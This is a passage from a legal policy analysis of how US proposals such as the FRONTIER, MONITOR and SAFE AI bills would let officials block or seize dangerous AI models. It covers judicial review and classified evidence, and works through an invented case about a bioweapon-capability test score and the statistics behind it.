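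The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Officials would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger left no time for it. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.

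One of the secretary's own officers could run that hearing, but the developer would still get more from it than Ralls or Hesai got from the courts. The department would have to hand over all the information the secretary relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The clause makes no exception for classified material, though officials would surely ask Congress for one.

A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model blocked, the secretary would have to issue a final order with a written statement of the facts and reasons. If the department had published methods for judging such risks, the secretary would also have to include a technical assessment that used them. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

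Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed it, except to hear claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a developer could lose the use of its model for six weeks without a judge considering whether the danger was real. The exception does not clearly cover a claim like the one Anthropic won in California, that officials had punished speech by misusing a valid power. A developer bringing such a claim would have to argue, under *Webster v. Doe*, that Congress had not clearly barred it.

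The federal district court in Washington would review final orders. It would have to set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit, and appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit. The judge would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test, so the burden would pass from the department to the developer.

The order would remain in force during the lawsuit, and the judge could stay it "only if" it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this would require the developer to prove its whole case to get a stay, instead of just showing that it was likely to win.

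Anyone who ignored the order and contested it later would risk fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could spend up to ten years in prison. A court enforcing a final order could not reconsider whether it was valid. That limit would weaken the protection *Reynolds* describes for criminal defendants, because prosecutors need not drop a case to keep test results secret if the results are irrelevant to any defense the law allows.

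Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Permission before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, after tests by independent organizations. The government would not need an emergency order to block an unapproved model, because releasing it would already be illegal. A developer that disagreed with a refusal would have to sue and, under the APA's ordinary rules, show that the refusal was arbitrary. The model would stay unreleased in the meantime. Officials could harm a developer almost as much by not answering as by refusing. The APA lets judges order an agency to act when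 it has delayed unreasonably, but they often tolerate long delays.

Whether releasing a model counts as speech remains unsettled. If courts decided that it does, a licensing law might have to provide stronger court review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's requirement that films be approved before they were shown. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a judge's ruling must be brief, and that the ruling must come promptly. Anthropic's draft is closer to those requirements than an ordinary licensing system would be.

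The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This could give a judge better evidence, because the government would have test results from before the dispute and the company's engineers would have had a chance to spot mistakes. Anthropic, by contrast, first saw the Pentagon's technical claims in a court filing.

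According to Hashim and colleagues, the secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. The first orders might therefore rest on weaker evidence than later ones.

For MONITOR and SAFE, the table gives the APA's ordinary rules, which apply unless Congress provides others.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
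|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the technical finding | A judge, on the department's petition | The commerce secretary | The Commerce Department, with independent testers | The commerce secretary, with government testers |
| When a court acts | Before the order | After a final order | After a refusal | After an order |
| Burden of proof | The government | The department at its hearing, then the developer in court | The developer | The developer |
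| Standard in court | A fresh decision without deference | Arbitrary and capricious | Arbitrary and capricious | Arbitrary and capricious |
| Deadline | Some time limits unfinished | Court sets a schedule within 10 days | None fixed | None fixed |
| The model meanwhile | In use | Blocked | Unreleased | Blocked, unless a judge grants a stay |

### None of these powers is a power to seize

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but not seize it. A FRONTIER order could still cover development and internal use as well as release, and would normally extend to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs. The lab would keep its weights, computers and managers, though it might not be able to run the weights lawfully.

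The SAFE draft comes closest to government control. Officials could limit how fast a company's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Officials would then direct some of a lab's most important decisions as regulators, without taking possession of the company.

The FRONTIER Act would also make a seizure harder to defend. Its emergency procedure would become the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a developer's use of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with that "purpose or effect," which would include taking the weights. If Congress passed it and a president seized a lab because of such a risk anyway, the seizure would probably fall into Jackson's third category, where presidential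 power is weakest.

Officials might still find a way around the exclusivity clause. It applies when the alleged danger comes from the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. It does not mention storage, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does. Government lawyers could argue that the clause does not cover seizing badly guarded weights to keep a foreign spy from stealing them. The government would still need another law authorizing the seizure.

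### Too slow or too late

Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft makes it very hard to block a dangerous model, perhaps harder than it is today. The department would have to build a detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and persuade a judge while people kept using the model. The draft also bars other officials from suspending a model, so nobody else could act during the court's review. Delay matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because no order can recall copies already downloaded.

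Developers can reply that review after the order may also come too late. A blocked model could be obsolete by the end of a lawsuit as long as Anthropic's in the D.C. Circuit, and customers who have moved to a competitor may not return even if a court finds that officials misread a test. Judges may also be reluctant to lift an order already in force, because they would take responsibility for whatever happens next.

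Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can authorize emergency wiretapping without waiting for a judge but must apply to the surveillance court within seven days. An AI law could adopt a similar compromise by letting the secretary freeze a model for a week and requiring the department to win a court order to extend the freeze. A judge would have little time in a week to examine a difficult evaluation, so the court might first rule only on a short extension. Officials could still respond to a real emergency on the same day, but they could not keep a model off the market for 45 days on a preliminary finding that no judge had read.

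The case for going to court first is stronger for a seizure, because returning copied weights does not make them secret again. An order to stop distributing the model would usually remove the urgency, so a judge could hear both sides before anyone took the weights. This would not apply if a theft were already under way or the developer seemed likely to disobey. Requiring a court order could also make the *General Dynamics* rule on secret evidence favor the lab.

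### Lawyers who can read the secret evidence

A judge told to decide without deference would need help understanding the evidence, as would one who only had to check whether the secretary's explanation made sense. Congress could let the developer's security-cleared lawyers see classified evaluations. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, cleared lawyers read classified evidence at a secure office near Washington, but they generally could not discuss it with their clients.

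Researchers at Seton Hall University's law school found that prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 cases but only 8 percent of the next 12. The change followed a 2010 decision in which the D.C. Circuit criticized a trial judge for considering each piece of evidence in isolation. Twelve cases is a small sample, and the government's evidence may have been stronger in them. But the prisoners' lawyers had much the same access to the evidence throughout, which suggests that access helps little if judges are unwilling to doubt the evidence.

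Lawyers' security clearances can also matter in cases that don't involve prisoners. In 2011, the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury, which had frozen an Oregon charity's assets, should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the evidence or letting a cleared lawyer see the evidence itself. The charity still lost because the court found that neither step would have changed the result.

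An AI lab's main difficulty is that a lawyer may read a test report and miss its flaws. A law could let a few of the lab's engineers see the report too. Some labs already employ people with clearances because the labs work for the government. However, the executive branch grants and can revoke clearances, so the law would need to prevent officials from choosing or removing the lab's experts during the case. Officials would also cite the A-12 litigation, where cleared access ended in leaks.

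The United Kingdom uses special advocates, security-cleared barristers who represent a person's interests in hearings that the person cannot attend. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and in 2013 it allowed secret hearings in civil lawsuits generally. A special advocate can question government witnesses and argue that officials should disclose more. But after reading the secret material, the advocate usually cannot discuss the case with the person without permission.

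Special advocates have caught serious mistakes. In 2006, one who was working on two terrorism cases noticed that the government's evidence about a false passport in one contradicted its evidence in the other. The discovery depended on luck, since an advocate working on only one of the cases would have seen nothing wrong.

Britain used control orders to restrict terrorism suspects' movements. In 2009 its highest court, following the European Court of Human Rights, held that people under these orders must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Two years later, a group of special advocates complained that they still could not, in practice, call their own evidence. This would be a severe handicap in an AI case. An advocate who suspected that testers had counted harmless answers as dangerous would need the original transcripts and a security-cleared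 biologist to check them.

Congress created a similar role in 1996, when it set up a special court for deporting alleged foreign terrorists and provided lawyers with security clearances to challenge secret evidence on behalf of some of them. The government brought no cases there for decades, so the court's history offers little evidence of how such lawyers would perform.

### Experts who answer to the judge

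Congress could help the judge directly by providing outside advisers, as it did for the surveillance court. That court usually hears only from the government. In 2011 one of its judges, John Bates, complained that officials had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program for the third time in less than three years. The judges had approved that collection without understanding how it worked. In 2015 Congress required the court to maintain a group of at least five outside advisers eligible for security clearances, and allowed it to appoint people for their technical expertise.

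In 2018, lawyers appointed under this system helped persuade the court that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted communications were partly unlawful. That dispute was largely legal, and much less is public about how well the technical advisers have worked. The system also depends on a judge noticing that a case needs outside help. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Judges had approved surveillance of Page four times without appointing anyone to argue against it.

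Federal judges can also appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The parties may question these experts, which they usually cannot do with an adviser who speaks to the judge privately. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to study whether silicone breast implants caused disease throughout the body, and in 1998 they reported that the evidence did not show this. Their work helped courts handle thousands of claims, but it took about two years, and a disputed AI model would probably be obsolete by then.

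Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges for the courts' research agency in 1993 and found that only about one in five had ever appointed an expert. Many thought one was rarely needed or did not want to interfere with the parties' control of the case. Judges who did appoint an expert almost always reached a result consistent with the expert's advice. If an AI expert had similar influence, the choice of expert could decide the case. Many qualified people have worked for AI developers or the government, so a judge would have trouble finding someone both sides trusted.

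Clearing a group of experts in advance, as the surveillance court does, would save time. The AI bills would also create outside evaluators who might already know the model. The July FRONTIER text would require evaluators for the largest developers to be licensed, to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and to keep their full reports and supporting materials for at least five years. A judge would have good reason to trust evaluators' results less under Anthropic's draft, which would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer the least demanding audits.

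Another test might help a reviewing judge most. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, but it would not let the judge order one.

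## One finding about a dangerous model, taken through review step by step

In this invented example, Congress has passed a law that lets the commerce secretary take control of a model's weights if the model "can complete" at least 50 percent of the tasks that an amateur trying to make a biological weapon would need help with, and if control is necessary to prevent mass casualties. Government testers remove a new model's safeguards and give it 200 such tasks. It completes 116, or 58 percent. The secretary signs a short determination reporting that score, and federal officers take the weights.

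The lab sues under the APA. The tasks, the answers and the testers' full report are classified, but the government does not claim the state secrets privilege, so the judge can read them in private.

### What the 50 percent refers to

The judge would interpret the statute without deferring to the secretary, and the first dispute would be over what the 50 percent threshold measures. If it refers to the score on the government's test, the lab has little to argue, because 116 is more than half of 200. If it refers to the model's ability on tasks of this kind, the 200 tasks are only a sample, like the people in an opinion poll, and a different sample might have produced a lower score. In this example, the judge agrees with the lab that the law is about ability, because the words "can complete" favor that reading.

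The lab would also argue that the law covers the model as customers use it, with safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, which differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards than Fable. A test of Mythos might therefore cross a threshold that a test of Fable would not. But the government has the better argument in a case about weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's filters.

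### The arithmetic of 58 percent

If the 200 tasks are independent, so that success on one does not make success on another more likely, the standard error of the score is √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score, so here it runs from 51 to 65 percent, entirely above the threshold.

However, test writers often produce many variations on one problem. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 20 groups of ten, each about a single laboratory step. A model that understands the step will tend to do well on the whole group. If the correlation between results within a group is one-third, ten tasks provide only as much information as 2.5 independent tasks, and the whole test only as much as 50.

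| Equivalent number of independent tasks | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance that a model with a true rate of 50% would score at least 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 51% to 65% | About 1 in 70 |
| 50 | 7 points | 44% to 72% | About 1 in 6 |

The finding can still be right even though the wider interval includes the threshold. The best estimate is still 58 percent, and if the testers knew nothing else about the model, there would be about an 87 percent chance that its true rate was above 50. Administrative law doesn't require a finding to reach 95 percent confidence. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a securities case about a cold remedy, the Supreme Court held that reports of harm can matter without being statistically significant. A judge would probably hold that substantial evidence supports the secretary's finding on either calculation. The lab would have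 a better complaint if the testers had warned about the similar tasks and the secretary had left the warning out.

Neither interval accounts for grading errors. The model cleared the threshold by 16 tasks, so if the graders wrongly accepted 17 answers, its correct score was 49.5 percent, below the threshold.

### What real test results look like

Developers publish comparable evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. In September 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 58 percent on a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Human experts had averaged 22 percent, so the model's score is stronger than it might look on its own.

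The virology test also shows how arbitrary a numerical threshold can be. Anthropic had recently updated the test's software. Between the old version and the new one, the scores of two earlier models changed from 56 to 59 percent for Mythos 5 and from 59 to 55 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. Yet if a law had set the threshold at 57 percent, the update would have moved Mythos 5 above it and Opus 5 below it.

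Mythos 5.1 scored 81 and 87 percent on two longer tasks about planning how to acquire a virus. Anthropic treats any score above 80 as notable. The model did much worse on a test of designing DNA that gets past manufacturers' screening, meeting every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to retire this test and admits that the automatic grading may pass designs that would not work and reject some valid approaches.

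Human reviewers disagreed even more. Two chemistry experts who tried to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging the risk, and it found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training. As a precaution, it treats the model as though it could. Anthropic took a similar step in 2025, when it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help such people. This uncertainty is a sensible reason for a company to add safeguards, but a secretary whose statute requires a finding that a model "can" do something needs better evidence than the testers' inability to rule it out.

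A more direct method is to give two groups the same task and let only one use the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The comparison measures how much the model helps, but each group had only eight to ten people, and they didn't test any of their plans in a laboratory. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, assessed six other developers and credited none of them with such a trial.

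### Faults the judge could find in the documents

A judge could find some faults in the invented finding without running a single task. Suppose the record contained the following:

| Fault | What the documents show | What the secretary would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated uncertainty | The testers reported a range of 44% to 72%, and the determination gives only 58% | Why the result is good enough despite the range |
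| A changed threshold | Regulations set the passing mark for each task at 8 points out of 10, and officials lowered it to 6 after the first results | Why 6 points is a better measure of success |
| No human baseline | No amateurs tried the tasks without the model | How officials know that amateurs would need help |
| Ignored contrary results | A second team's test produced a score of 46% | Why the first test is more reliable |

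Changing a threshold is not always improper. Anthropic's policy on new kinds of biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. The updated threshold in its *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company says its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help. A company may rewrite its own policy, but an agency that lowers a threshold after seeing the results has to justify the change, and a judge can discover it by comparing dates.

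The missing baseline matters because the invented law counts only tasks on which an amateur would need help. If amateurs with an internet connection could complete 90 of the 200 tasks, those 90 should not have been in the test, and most of the model's 116 successes might have come from them.

The contrary result could also change the estimated success rate. Suppose the second team used 200 different tasks and the model completed 92 of them. The two tests combined would show 208 successes in 400 tasks, or 52 percent, with an interval of 47 to 57 percent even if every task were independent. The secretary might have had a good reason to disregard the second test, perhaps because that team gave the model too little time, but the secretary would have to state that reason.

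All this depends on the second report being in the record. In 1984 a federal judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction for defying the wartime orders against Japanese Americans, because the government had withheld relevant information from the Supreme Court four decades earlier. The justices had relied on the government to give them all the relevant information, much as a judge reading a classified test report would.

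Other faults take an expert to find. A judge could not tell whether the tasks cover the steps at which amateurs fail, whether the model had seen the answers during training, whether the testers had given it suitable tools, or whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

An expert could start by checking a sample. Suppose a court-appointed biologist re-marked 50 of the 116 accepted answers, chosen at random, and rejected eight. At that rate, about 19 of the 116 would be wrong, and the model would fall below the threshold. The true number could plausibly be from about 11 to 30, but the estimate would still give the judge a strong reason to make the department re-mark the rest.

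### From a score to an attack

The secretary also had to find that control of the weights was necessary to prevent mass casualties. A test score cannot establish that on its own, because someone would still have to want to use the model for an attack, gain access to it, obtain materials and avoid discovery.

Even the technical part of the forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. If an attack takes ten steps and the model gives usable help on each one 58 percent of the time, an attacker with one try at each step has about a 0.4 percent chance of completing all ten (0.58^10). If the attacker can recognize a failure and try each step up to three times, the same test score gives a chance of about 46 percent.

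In Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward. This suggests that many amateurs would not know when to try again, though a later model might make fewer mistakes or catch its own.

A judge could require the secretary to state which assumption the forecast uses and why. Courts defer most to scientific predictions of this kind, which involve choosing between reasonable assumptions, so the lab would probably lose if the secretary had explained the choice.

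### Whether judges should defer on facts

In *National Security Fact Deference* (2009), the law professor Robert Chesney found that judges often defer to the government's account of disputed facts in security cases without offering a coherent justification. He proposed that judges consider separately whether the government has better information and whether it has more expertise, and that officials show they actually and reliably used these advantages.

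Under Chesney's test, a judge reviewing the invented finding would ask who wrote the tasks, who marked the answers and whether those people thought the model had crossed the threshold. If the department's biologists had called the result inconclusive and the secretary had overruled them, their expertise would be a reason to doubt the finding. Supporters of deference reply that judges are generalists who usually have no training in security matters, as Chesney acknowledged. But a critic of special deference notes on The Volokh Conspiracy that courts already decide complex technical disputes, including ones about nuclear waste and antitrust.

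Secret information is a weaker reason to defer when the judge can read it too. Chesney argued that officials can put a judge in much the same position as their own by sharing what they have collected. Turner (2009), in *The Constitutional Foundation for Fact Deference in National Security Cases*, answered that some decisions require detailed knowledge of foreign relations that officials cannot easily pass on. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, the United States waited several days to condemn the invasion because Argentina was helping with a covert operation in Central America. A judge unaware of the operation might have ruled in a way that ended Argentina's cooperation.

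Turner's example has little bearing on 200 test answers, which a judge and a cleared biologist can read in a few days. It would matter much more if the secretary had acted on a foreign intelligence service's warning that someone was about to steal the weights.

Turner also worried that experts answering a lawsuit would have less time for security work. Chesney thought courts should deal with efficiency and secrecy by means other than deference. A judge could hold a closed hearing, limit the number of documents officials must produce, and let them act first. An urgent threat might justify taking the weights before a hearing, but it wouldn't show that the graders marked 116 answers correctly.

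The accountability argument for deference is that voters can remove a president who misjudges a danger but cannot remove a federal judge. Chesney accepted that this deserves weight. It supports letting officials decide how much risk the country should accept, because voters can debate that choice. It gives much less support to deferring to officials on the model's score, because voters cannot see the tasks or the answers.

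*Executive Control of Official Facts and the Limits of Constitutional Accountability* (2026) raises the further difficulty that official findings both trigger legal powers and help determine how far courts and Congress can check them. An official who controls the finding therefore also has some control over the oversight. Spaulding, Bellinger and colleagues (2026), a group of former officials and judges, argue that meaningful judicial scrutiny of security claims strengthens democratic legitimacy.

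The government's strongest argument is about the harm that mistakes would do. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model with its developer would do nine times as much harm as wrongly seizing a safe one. Officials would then be right to act whenever the chance of danger exceeded 10 percent. If we treat the 87 percent calculated above as the chance that the model is dangerous, the case for acting looks overwhelming.

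But that calculation assumes the only alternative to seizure is doing nothing. If guarding the weights would remove 99 percent of the danger, seizure would be the better choice only if the chance exceeded about 92 percent, so 87 percent would no longer be enough. Nobody knows whether nine is the right ratio or whether guarding them would be that effective. Chesney thought the competing interests in security cases were often too hard to weigh to justify designing fact-finding to favor either kind of mistake. Congress could still choose to do so by requiring stronger proof for a seizure than for a temporary block.

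Judges may also defer in order to protect public confidence in the courts, which would suffer if a judge returned a model that someone later used in an attack. Chesney treated that concern as a real consideration. It explains why a judge might hesitate, but it does not make the test more accurate.

Turner attributed part of this deference to the Constitution, which gives the President wide discretion over foreign relations and intelligence. That reasoning applies poorly to whether an American company's model can help an amateur. Turner also conceded that the case for deference weakens when fundamental constitutional rights are at stake.

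### Milder measures and the official reason

A judge considering whether seizure was necessary would ask what else the secretary could have done. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models entirely (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The department's order had taken the models out of use for more than two weeks without the department taking possession of the weights.

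The lab would also argue that its safeguards made seizure unnecessary. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who could bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. It judged the remaining risk low but not negligible.

Government lawyers could reply that safeguards sometimes fail without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months, during which about 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of flagged conversations. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said the discovery made other unknown failures more likely. A similar episode at the invented lab would give the secretary good reason to distrust its promises. But it would support outside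 inspection more directly than seizure, since inspectors could check whether the filters were running.

The lab would also claim that it should have had a chance to answer the test results before the seizure. It might have pointed out the 17 doubtful answers or shown that the testers had used the wrong settings. If officials said the danger left no time for a response, they would find it hard to explain a six-week gap between the result and the seizure.

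The judge would look for pretext mainly in the order of events and officials' public statements. If the secretary had promised to "take over" the lab before anyone tested the model, the lab could ask for evidence from outside the record. McPherson quotes Ninth Circuit Judge Salvador Mendoza, who wrote in January 2026 that when officials repeatedly announce an improper reason, courts should "believe them the first time." A judge who found pretext would set the order aside without deciding whether the true rate was above 50 percent, so a secretary who disliked the company might still be right about its model.

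### Getting the weights back

If the lab won, officers could return its computers and files within a day. Its managers would regain control and could run and sell the model again. But this would not undo all the effects of the seizure, whereas Anthropic's customers in July only needed the company to switch its models back on. Officials might have copied the weights, studied how the model worked or used its answers to train another model. Engineers might have left, and competitors might have caught up.

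A useful order would therefore cover more than the original files. It would require officials to delete every copy, every modified version and any model they had trained on the seized model's answers. Officials would also have to list everyone who had access and swear that they had complied with the order. The lab could not easily check this if the copies were on classified systems, so the judge might appoint an inspector with a security clearance.

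The government might ask to keep one copy for an appeal or a new test. A judge could leave an encrypted copy with a neutral custodian and allow nobody to open it without permission.

Money could make up for some of the loss. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data a pesticide maker had given to the government, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment and that disclosing them can be a taking. The Court also held that judges should not block a lawful taking for public use when the owner can sue for compensation. A lab that wanted its weights back should therefore focus mainly on proving the seizure was unlawful.

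The remedy would also depend on what the secretary had done wrong. If the law did not cover the model, the government should return the weights. If the secretary had only failed to explain the 46 percent result, the judge might send the case back to the department and leave the seizure in place, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai's listing. Testers could then run the model again, get 56 percent and explain the result better. Wang (2026) notes that the judges in Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case asked how a fixed ruling could suit a technology that changes so quickly. By the time a court ruled on the invented model, the lab might have trained a stronger one.

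An interim order could protect much that a final judgment could not restore. The APA lets a reviewing court postpone an agency's action or "preserve status or rights" while a case is pending. If the lab reached a judge before officers copied the weights, the court could stay the seizure on condition that the lab stopped outside access to the model and left the weights where they were. The lab and a court-appointed custodian could each hold part of the encryption key, so neither could open the files alone. The government and the lab could then watch a new test on tasks that neither side had chosen alone.

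If officers already had the weights, the judge could order them to seal every copy, stop all training and experiments, and keep records of any access. The lab should also get a secure copy for its own tests, because it could not challenge the 58 percent figure without one.

The government would object that these arrangements put a judge in charge of guarding a dangerous model. The objection would be strongest if officials had evidence that a spy worked at the lab, because the spy might already have a copy or might help someone defeat the encryption. To address the risk of theft, a judge could then let the government hold the weights in a secure facility but forbid it to use them until it had proved its case.
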